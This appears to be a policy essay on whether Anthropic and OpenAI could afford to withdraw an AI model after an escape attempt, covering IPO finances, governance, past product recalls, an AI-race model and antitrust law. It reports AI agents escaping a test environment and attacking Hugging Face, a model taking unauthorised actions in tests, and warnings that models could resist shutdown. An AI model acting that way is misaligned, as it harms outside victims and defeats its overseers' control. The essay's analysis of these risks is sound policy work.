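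Anthropic has warned investors that slower growth than it expects could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Most of its revenue varies with use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller, specialised cloud companies, as thezvi notes. Amazon could wait for a late payment, but a small cloud company that has borrowed to buy the chips might not be able to.

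### OpenAI's thinner margin

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it doesn't publish accounts. In March 2026 it announced that investors had committed $122 billion in a funding round. The best public clue to its losses is in the September 2025 quarter accounts of Microsoft, which then owned about 27% of OpenAI. They implied that OpenAI had lost around $12 billion in those three months.

If OpenAI had all $122 billion in hand and kept losing $12 billion a quarter, the money would last about ten quarters. A withdrawal that removed half of its current revenue would add roughly $6 billion a quarter to the losses, so the money would last less than seven quarters. Both estimates are only illustrative, because OpenAI has been spending the money since March, its revenue and costs have grown since 2025, and investors did not provide the whole $122 billion at once.

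OpenAI's spending commitments are also large compared with its revenue. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Press reports in early 2026 described a lower target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. OpenAI's annualised revenue is now about $50 billion, so it could not pay for either plan without rapid growth or new investors.

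The main difference between the two companies is that Anthropic has just raised its money and OpenAI is still raising it. If Anthropic had caught an escape attempt in the week before it priced its shares, it would have had to tell prospective investors and would probably have postponed the sale, putting about $105 billion of new money at risk. The lost sales from a withdrawal, about $0.6 billion a week, would have been small by comparison. The decision to withdraw a model is much easier for Anthropic now that it has the money, whereas OpenAI would have to make it while asking investors for funds.

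### What investors did when developers talked of slowing down

Anthropic wasn't yet listed when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September, so there was no share price to show the market's first response. The nearest substitute is the company's valuation before and after. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*, and at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November.

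Investors had not paid as much as Anthropic hoped. Earlier discussions had mentioned a valuation of $2 trillion, but at the start of November large investors told the company and its advisers that $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion would be more suitable, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Asianet Newsable summarised. They were worried about volatile markets, their existing exposure to AI, political opposition to data centres, and how soon the big cloud companies would profit from AI. The reported reasons did not include Amodei's call or the July break-ins.

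Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Rai's *Anthropic IPO*. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, up 17%, while the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 each fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

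On the same day, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deploying models, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Investors who bought the shares had therefore been warned, but they may have bought because they didn't expect the promise to cost much. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 shortly before the sale, and thezvi reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The listing is good evidence that investors will accept a promise of caution from a company that is growing by 47% a quarter, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to lost sales.

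OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and it later delayed its listing and cut the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion. But its revenue had also stopped growing, users disliked its newest model, and AI shares in general had fallen. The shelved release may have contributed, though the stalled revenue seems a better explanation for why investors lost interest. The market slump can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic sold its shares during it. If investors agree to the reduced valuation, it would still be 47% above the one OpenAI obtained in March.

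Investors might also overreact to a short withdrawal because of how Anthropic calculates its run rate. According to National Law Review, it multiplies usage fees from the previous 28 days by 13, then adds a year's worth of monthly subscriptions. Suppose a two-week withdrawal cost Anthropic $1 billion in usage fees, all within one 28-day period. The reported run rate would fall by $13 billion, or about a sixth, even if every customer had already come back. Anthropic could easily explain the distortion, but it might have to do so while its share price was falling.

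### Three products that companies withdrew

Other industries offer better evidence of what a withdrawal does to a company's value. Merck stopped selling Vioxx, a painkiller, in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Samsung discontinued the Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 because its batteries caught fire. Aviation regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

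| Product | Who forced the withdrawal | Fall in share price | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Merck itself, on evidence from its own trial | About 27% in one day | About $6.6 billion in major settlements, plus lost sales of some $2.5 billion a year |
| Galaxy Note 7 | Samsung, with regulators and phone networks pressing it | About 8% on the day it stopped sales worldwide | More than $5 billion in lost operating profit |
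| 737 MAX | Regulators, starting with China's | About 11% in the first two trading days after the second crash | About $20 billion by the end of 2020 |

A fall of 8% to 27% from Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading would wipe out between $140 billion and $470 billion. Shareholders would bear that loss, and the company's bank balance would not change. But after a 27% fall, Anthropic would have to sell 37% more shares to raise the same amount. Employees paid partly in shares would also be poorer, and competitors could hire them more easily.

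Samsung's case resembles a failed rollback. It recalled the phone two weeks after launch and gave customers replacements with batteries from another supplier. Some of the replacements caught fire too, because their batteries had a different fault. Samsung was right to respond quickly at first, but it trusted the replacement too soon and had to withdraw the product twice. A company with other sources of income can nevertheless recover quickly from losing even a flagship product. Samsung's shares reached record highs within a few months, helped by strong memory chip sales.

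Waiting badly hurt both Merck and Boeing. A study in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Merck's drug Vioxx, but Merck didn't withdraw it until September 2004, within days of learning the results of a later trial. Much of the litigation that followed was about those four years. Boeing kept the MAX in service after the first crash, in October 2018, and was still defending the aircraft's safety after the second. The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, and during that time Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive.

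In February 2020, banks agreed to lend Boeing nearly $14 billion, even though the MAX was still grounded with no firm date for its return. They could see that airlines still wanted the aircraft and that Boeing would probably get it back into the air. An AI developer would likewise find it easier to borrow if it could say what had gone wrong and what would have to happen before the model returned.

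Anthropic differs from Boeing, Merck and Samsung in several ways that weaken the comparison. Airlines had few alternatives to Boeing because Airbus, the other large manufacturer, had a waiting list of several years, whereas Anthropic's customers could move to a rival the same day. Merck and Samsung also sold many products unrelated to the faulty one, while a fault in one Claude model would make people doubt the others. And investors value Anthropic mainly for growth it has yet to achieve, so bad news about its future could make its shares fall further than Merck's did.

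Most of the Vioxx settlements, and part of Boeing's costs, compensated people for harm the product had already done. A developer that caught an escape attempt early might have harmed nobody, so it would lose sales but might avoid the compensation that made those withdrawals so expensive. This is a large advantage, and the developer would risk losing it by waiting for a clearer incident before withdrawing the model.

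A listed company that hides an incident also takes a legal risk that a private one mostly avoids. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors that models could "resist shutdown". American courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. If Anthropic caught an escape attempt, kept selling the model and repeated the same general warning, its shareholders might have grounds to sue once the attempt became public. Merck paid $830 million to settle with shareholders who said it had misled them about Vioxx.

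Keeping quiet might not protect the share price for long. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, so its shareholders are exposed to other developers' mistakes as well as its own. That gives investors who own shares in several AI companies a reason to want each of them to withdraw a dangerous model, even if the first to do so loses some sales to another.

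### Who could overrule the decision?

Public shareholders could not vote to put a withdrawn Claude model back on sale. Shareholders rarely vote on what a company sells. They can influence such decisions by electing directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but Anthropic has left its public shareholders little power to elect directors.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company, Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of them control the share's votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

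These arrangements would help the founders withdraw a model if investors objected. A hedge fund could buy a large stake and demand that sales resume, but it couldn't replace the board. Most founders who need money in a crisis have to give up some power to get it, but these founders could sell new shares to cover the losses without losing control, because their special share keeps its 50.1% however many ordinary shares the company issues.

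The same votes would equally protect the founders if they decided to keep selling a model they should withdraw. Only the Trust could plausibly force a withdrawal that the founders opposed. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with others who would, which might take weeks when the company had only days. thezvi says that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

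The founders also have their own money at stake. Each held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the first day's closing price, each stake was worth more than $23 billion, and a fall like Merck's would cost each founder over $6 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the selfish reason to keep selling the model, but they may still want more money to give to good causes.

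Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company warns investors that pursuing this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value. A director who voted for a withdrawal would therefore have a strong defense if shareholders sued.

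Public benefit corporation status permits a withdrawal but would rarely compel one. Directors have wide discretion in balancing the different interests, and Delaware law lets only shareholders with large enough holdings sue to enforce the duty to balance them, so a stranger whose computer the model had broken into could not use that duty to get the model withdrawn. Ordinary companies have much of the same freedom. Merck, for example, was not a public benefit corporation when it stopped selling a drug that brought in about a tenth of its revenue.

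### When formal control was not enough

In November 2023, OpenAI's board could not enforce its decision to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, even though it had formal control of the company. OpenAI belonged to a nonprofit, and its investors had no right to appoint directors. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. After the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

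The board was removing a leader, not a model, and explained its reasons poorly, so a withdrawal backed by published evidence might fare better. Still, investors reversed the board's decision without casting a vote. They had the support of the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying together.

Anthropic's employees now have a similar interest. The listing made thousands of them millionaires, Gulf News reports, though many will have to wait before they can sell. Anthropic has set out about 23 dates or events on which it may release shareholders from their agreements not to sell, according to National Law Review. A withdrawal just before one of these would cost employees money just as they were about to be able to sell. But many employees joined because they care about safety, and some would probably resign if the company kept selling a model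 that had tried to escape. Employees could therefore push the founders for or against a withdrawal, and the founders would find a staff revolt much harder to ignore than a shareholder resolution.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. Under the terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the board, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. That power applies more clearly to blocking a new release than to withdrawing a model that customers already use, although a determined committee could presumably interpret it to cover both.

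The delayed listing gives OpenAI some protection. It has no public share price to fall within minutes of an announcement, and it doesn't have to report its revenue every quarter. But weak demand for its shares was a sufficient commercial reason to delay. OpenAI also still needs money from private investors, who can postpone a payment, lower the price they offer for shares or ask when the model will be back on sale.

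### Shareholders that also supply and resell

Anthropic's most powerful investors, Google and Amazon, hold Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally cannot vote. The seven companies in the $26 billion private sale (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC) bought the same kind. These shares are exempt from the underwriters' restrictions on early selling, Rzeczpospolita reports, and they generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. A large partner that disliked a withdrawal could therefore sell its shares but generally could not vote against the decision.

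As suppliers and resellers, Amazon and Google could also apply pressure by refusing Anthropic extra capacity at short notice or promoting a rival's models more prominently to cloud customers. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies might favour their own competing products in pricing, placement or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit.

Amazon and Google would each have conflicting interests in a withdrawal. As resellers, they would lose fees on every missed sale, and as shareholders, they would lose from a fall in Anthropic's value. As suppliers, they would still receive their take-or-pay payments, so they would care more about whether Anthropic could pay them in 2029 than about a few weeks of sales. Google might gain, since some customers Anthropic turned away would buy its Gemini models instead.

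Amazon and Google also run Claude in their own data centres. If a model tried to escape, it might use their machines, and other customers of their clouds could be among the victims. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to want a suspect model switched off quickly, even if that reduced the value of their stakes. Amazon's part in the order against Fable 5 suggests that it doesn't always put the value of its stake first.

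## Whether less careful rivals would take the withdrawn model's place

If Anthropic withdrew a model, Google and OpenAI would sell to some of the customers it turned away. A developer that wants to keep a suspect model on sale can cite those lost customers to argue that withdrawing it would make the world less safe. The argument holds only if customers switch, the company they switch to is less careful, that company keeps its gain after the withdrawal ends, and the gain adds more danger than the withdrawal removes.

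### Where the customers would go

No developer has published figures on where Claude Fable 5's users went during its 19 days off sale in June. Anthropic's growth slowed that month and recovered in July, so most users probably waited or used another Claude model, though Fable 5 had been available for only three days before it was withdrawn.

The closest evidence on usage comes from Vercel's gateway, where open-weight models processed 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August, Yeni Şafak reports. The suspension happened between those months and may have led some programmers to try open-weight models. But those models were also improving, and the suspension can hardly explain most of such a large shift.

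Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent through Vercel in August, which leaves at most about a third for the open-weight models. Customers seem to have sent those models their cheap, high-volume work and kept paying Anthropic for the rest. If Anthropic withdrew a model, these customers could redirect more of their work the same day. But they aren't typical, because people choose a gateway like Vercel's partly to make switching easy.

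Customers would also find low prices elsewhere. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. The Chinese firm Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Some customers would leave during a withdrawal, and more would leave if it were long. The evidence from June suggests that few would leave in the first three weeks if the fallback model were good.

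### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 lead changes among frontier models between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Frequent releases continued in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

When leads are this short, a few weeks' withdrawal is expensive. A model attracts the most new customers while nothing better is on sale, and a three-week withdrawal would use up more than 40% of a typical seven-week lead. If a model earned an extra $300 million a week while it led, the withdrawal would lose $900 million of the $2.1 billion in extra revenue from those seven weeks. The developer couldn't make up the lost weeks later, because its rivals would keep releasing models during the investigation. Over 13 weeks the lead would typically change about twice, so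 the withdrawn model might be outdated when it returned.

But the developer can also recover quickly. A rival that picks up its customers has only about seven weeks before another model takes the lead, and that model may be the developer's own. If training continues and the next model is free of the fault, the developer misses one turn in the lead. If the fault also delays the next model, it could miss several, and its customers would have more reason to stay with a rival.

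Anthropic more or less missed a round of competition in the third quarter, but thezvi thinks it clearly had the best model available again with Opus 5.5. That is one commentator's judgement of quality, though Anthropic's run rate did keep rising through October.

Epoch's count probably overstates how much business moves each time the lead changes, since most customers don't need the best model.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch research cited by Yeni Şafak. A developer that rolled back to a four-month-old model would therefore be selling something customers could roughly match with a free download. The short gap also limits how much withdrawing a model that helps hackers can reduce misuse, because a comparable open-weight model may soon be permanently available. An escape attempt, however, comes at least partly from how a particular model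 was trained, so another developer's model could be just as capable without the same tendency to try to escape.

### Is the rival less careful?

Anthropic is probably the developer best known for caution, but the incidents of 2026 don't clearly set it apart from its rivals. In one set of British tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, according to Dagens PS, a Swedish business site. The count means little unless we know how many times each model ran, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic sells widely. Still, it isn't clear that a customer who left Anthropic over these results would be moving to a more dangerous model.

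*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that in July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. If he is right, the leading companies are too similar for any of them to assume that its customers are safer staying with it than switching to a rival.

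The premise is easier to defend when the rival makes open-weight models. Users can run those models unmonitored, and the developer can't withdraw them if it finds a fault. Even a careful company would face both problems after releasing the weights. A developer that uses the rival argument should therefore say where it expects its customers to go, because its case is stronger if they would move to downloaded models than to Google.

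### Whether the switch would add danger

A rough calculation shows when withdrawal would increase the immediate risk. Let *a* be the risk per unit of use of the suspect model, *b* the same risk for a rival's model, and *m* the fraction of use that moves to the rival. Assume the rest stops or goes to a safe fallback. Withdrawal then increases the immediate risk only if *m* × *b* is greater than *a*. If half the use moved, the rival's model would have to be more than twice as dangerous as a model that had just tried to escape, and if a quarter moved, more than four times as dangerous.

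The result is less reassuring if the fallback isn't safe. If the fallback is exactly as faulty as the withdrawn model, withdrawal would increase the risk even if the rival's model were only slightly worse. The developer would then have good reason to fix or replace the fallback, but not to keep selling the suspect model.

In most cases, then, the argument about rivals has to rely on longer-term effects. A careless company would use its new customers' money to build the next, more powerful model, and to keep up, other developers would take fewer precautions.

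### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition reduces caution. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). This *s* is unrelated to the revenue share in the earlier formula. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

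A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, ε × *s* × *e*/*µ*, equals the cost, ε/*n*. That gives:

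*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *µ* set to 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |

Teams are less cautious here when there are more of them and when there is more enmity between them. A higher *µ* makes them more cautious, because capability then matters more and cutting corners gains a team less. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability.

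If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes less care when its lead is smaller. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2. Frontier developers are probably closest to this version, since they can try out each other's models as soon as those models go on sale. Epoch's seven-week median suggests that their leads are usually small.

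If a withdrawal took one of three teams with an enmity of 1 out of the race for good, the chance of disaster under the formula would fall from 67% to 50%, because the other two would be under less pressure. This fall doesn't fit the argument about less careful rivals, but the formula can't show any harm from losing a careful team, because all the teams in it choose the same safety level.

Suppose, as a variation, that three developers are equally likely to win, one has a safety level of 0.9 and two have 0.5, and none changes its behaviour. The chance of disaster is about 37%, and it would rise to 50% if the careful developer left for good.

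Now suppose the careful developer catches its model trying to escape. If it keeps the model in use, its safety level falls to 0.8 and the chance of disaster rises to 40%. If it withdraws the model, its safety level stays at 0.9, but its chance of winning drops from 33% to 30%. The chance of disaster is then 38%, so withdrawing is safer, and would be more dangerous only if the developer's chance of winning fell below 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how much a withdrawal reduces the developer's chance of winning. The lead changes about every seven weeks, so a short withdrawal probably wouldn't reduce that chance by a quarter, but a year-long one might.

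Armstrong and colleagues model a race to build AI, but they leave out most of what matters commercially about a withdrawal. In their model, the race ends when one team builds the AI, and that team determines the outcome. Each team chooses its safety level before the AI exists, so no team can find a fault later, take the product off sale and bring it back. The model also has no governments and no customers who might prefer a safer product. They acknowledge that it could be extended to give teams different levels of enmity or let the race unfold gradually. They offer a good reason to expect less caution when competition is close, but they don't show that any particular withdrawal would backfire.

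### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic used to make promises about pausing that did not depend on what its rivals did, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company repeated that it would not train or deploy models without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

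Anthropic abandoned that approach in February 2026. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it did so because it feared that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast everyone moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

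GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Reaching a dangerous capability threshold could have forced Anthropic into expensive safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise to withdraw any model that tries to escape would have the same weakness, since a developer could avoid withdrawing the model by calling the incident something else.

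Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to think the company had promised to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay, but only in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety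 argument. Anthropic must then match those competitors, and delay if it can't.

A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic would release it from both commitments. Epoch found leads so short that Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up. Anthropic's policy more or less adopts the behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues predicted, in which the leader takes more care only when it is well ahead.

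The commitments also cover few of today's products. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is probably the cause. A coding agent could try to escape long before it reached that level. The policy also refers to delaying deployment, which isn't quite the same as withdrawing a model that customers already use.

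The policy does deal with less capable models that might commit sabotage, though more weakly. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. A developer whose model had just tried to escape would find that argument harder to make. But Anthropic itself promises only to describe the risk and its precautions in public reports. It expects to meet the stricter standard but doesn't guarantee that it will.

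Since April, the policy has also said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases the policy doesn't otherwise cover. Anthropic described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The added sentence leaves the company free to decide whether to withdraw a model after an escape attempt.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

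Amodei then called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. He said this would give companies time to make their models safe, and that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He proposed that frontier developers first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then agree on safety standards and limits with other developers in democratic countries. Governments would eventually seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. Amodei thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

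Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company said its call for a slower pace concerned models that could fully automate AI research. The release is consistent with Anthropic's policy, and the call never included a promise to stop selling current models. It also shows that a developer can compete hard with its current models while taking an approach aimed at the next generation.

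Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus, warning that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar safety measures, Yeni Şafak reports. It also warned that it might discover new capabilities only after deployment and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic therefore treats withdrawal as a real possibility, but no public policy commits it to withdrawing a model after an escape attempt.

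### Objections to keeping the model on sale

A company could excuse almost any risk by saying that a rival's model would be worse. One test of whether it means this seriously is whether it can name evidence that would make it withdraw the model even if its rivals did nothing. If it can't, fear of rivals isn't what decides the matter. A defender could reply that the right threshold depends on how careless the rivals are, so nobody can fix it in advance. That is a fair objection to setting an exact number, but a company could still promise, for example, to withdraw any model that copied its own weights to an outside machine, whatever its rivals were doing.

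A rival's model may have the same fault. Developers use similar training methods, and the similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make a shared fault quite plausible. Moving customers from one faulty model to another would then achieve little, which seems to favour keeping the model on sale. But evidence of a common fault is also more valuable, because every developer can use it to test its own models. A developer could publish that evidence without withdrawing its model, but rivals and governments would probably take it less seriously if the model were still on sale.

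A developer can stop selling a model and go on studying it, so a withdrawal mainly deprives safety research of income. But Anthropic has enough money to cover a 13-week withdrawal many times over, and only about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Dagens PS. If extra income were divided the same way, each dollar spent on computing for safety would come with nearly $16 for other research, much of which presumably makes models more capable. One week is a small sample, and some general research also makes models safer, but on these figures continued sales are an expensive way to fund safety research.

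A public withdrawal might also persuade rivals or governments to act, and recent history gives some support to this. Felstead recounts that tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking developers to pause large training runs for six months, but no developer did. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after the Hugging Face attack, several rivals backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators. The companies seem to have responded more to a real incident than to the letter, although what they offered required little sacrifice.

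A withdrawal would also be harder to dismiss as publicity than a warning. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of September's warnings might be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' share sales, Dagens PS reports. A developer that gave up half a billion dollars a week would at least show that it believed its own evidence. Still, President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. A company shouldn't withdraw a model only because it expects others to follow.

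### Stopping together

If all the leading developers withdrew comparable models at once, customers would have no frontier rival to turn to, and the argument against withdrawing would be much weaker. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, agreements let teams move away from cutting safety to keep up with each other. Trust also helps, since halving the enmity among three teams lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%.

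Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that could be adapted to withdrawals. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. A notice about an escape attempt would need enough detail for the other developers to look for the same behaviour in their own models.

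Such a scheme would be harder on customers. A bank or hospital with a second supplier can carry on when one developer withdraws a model, but a second supplier wouldn't help much if every supplier withdrew at once. Developers would therefore need tested fallback models even more than now. A false alarm would also be much more expensive, because it would take several companies' products off the market.

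Some customers could escape the scheme by moving to open-weight models or to companies outside it. Chinese developers would probably stay out, at least at first. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* newspaper described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

Critics also suspect the large developers of wanting to limit competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would burden newcomers and favour established companies. It questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives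 can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the slowdown is winning the race.

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has answered similar criticism by saying Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. It also reports that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Such an exemption would answer part of the cartel charge, but it would also let some companies keep selling during a coordinated withdrawal. That might not matter much while their models are weaker, as long as the exemption ends when they catch up.

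### What competition law allows

A developer acting alone can lawfully withdraw its own model, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, applies only to agreements between companies. The developer could probably also lawfully publish its evidence and leave each rival to decide separately what to do. Felstead says that purely voluntary pauses, which each company chooses for itself under public pressure, raise little legal concern.

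An agreement to withdraw models together would be much riskier. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat some agreements, including plain agreements to restrict output, as illegal without considering the reasons for them. Felstead thinks a court could put a joint pause in that category. A joint withdrawal looks even more like a restriction of output, because it would take existing products away from customers.

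A safety motive might not protect developers from antitrust claims. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Court treated this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a developer that lost could owe triple damages, and even one that won might spend years in court.

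To make an agreement work, companies would want firm commitments, prompt notice, compliance checks and penalties for anyone who kept selling. As Felstead points out, a court could treat these features as proof of an anticompetitive agreement. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each company instead signed its own contract with a shared auditor that ran the tests and triggered the pauses. Some legal risk would remain, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's sales.

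Companies have more room to cooperate on safety work. Holland & Knight says a court would view an agreement to slow down together very differently from one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Felstead (2025) says that joint safety testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risk, but warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from these. Outside evaluators raise fewer antitrust problems because a company can give them access without agreeing anything with its competitors. They could also help settle any suspicion that a developer had rigged an escape attempt.

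Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it provides neither mediation nor a waiver. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms don't require companies to withdraw a model after an escape attempt or authorise them to do so together. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

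Congress could largely remove the legal problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, since companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The government showed with its June order against Fable 5 that it can already force a withdrawal within hours, but the order applied to a single developer and left its competitors free to keep selling. To prevent them from gaining, the government would have to cover every model with the same fault, and it would first have to identify those models.

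## What developers stopped, and kept selling, after the incidents of 2026

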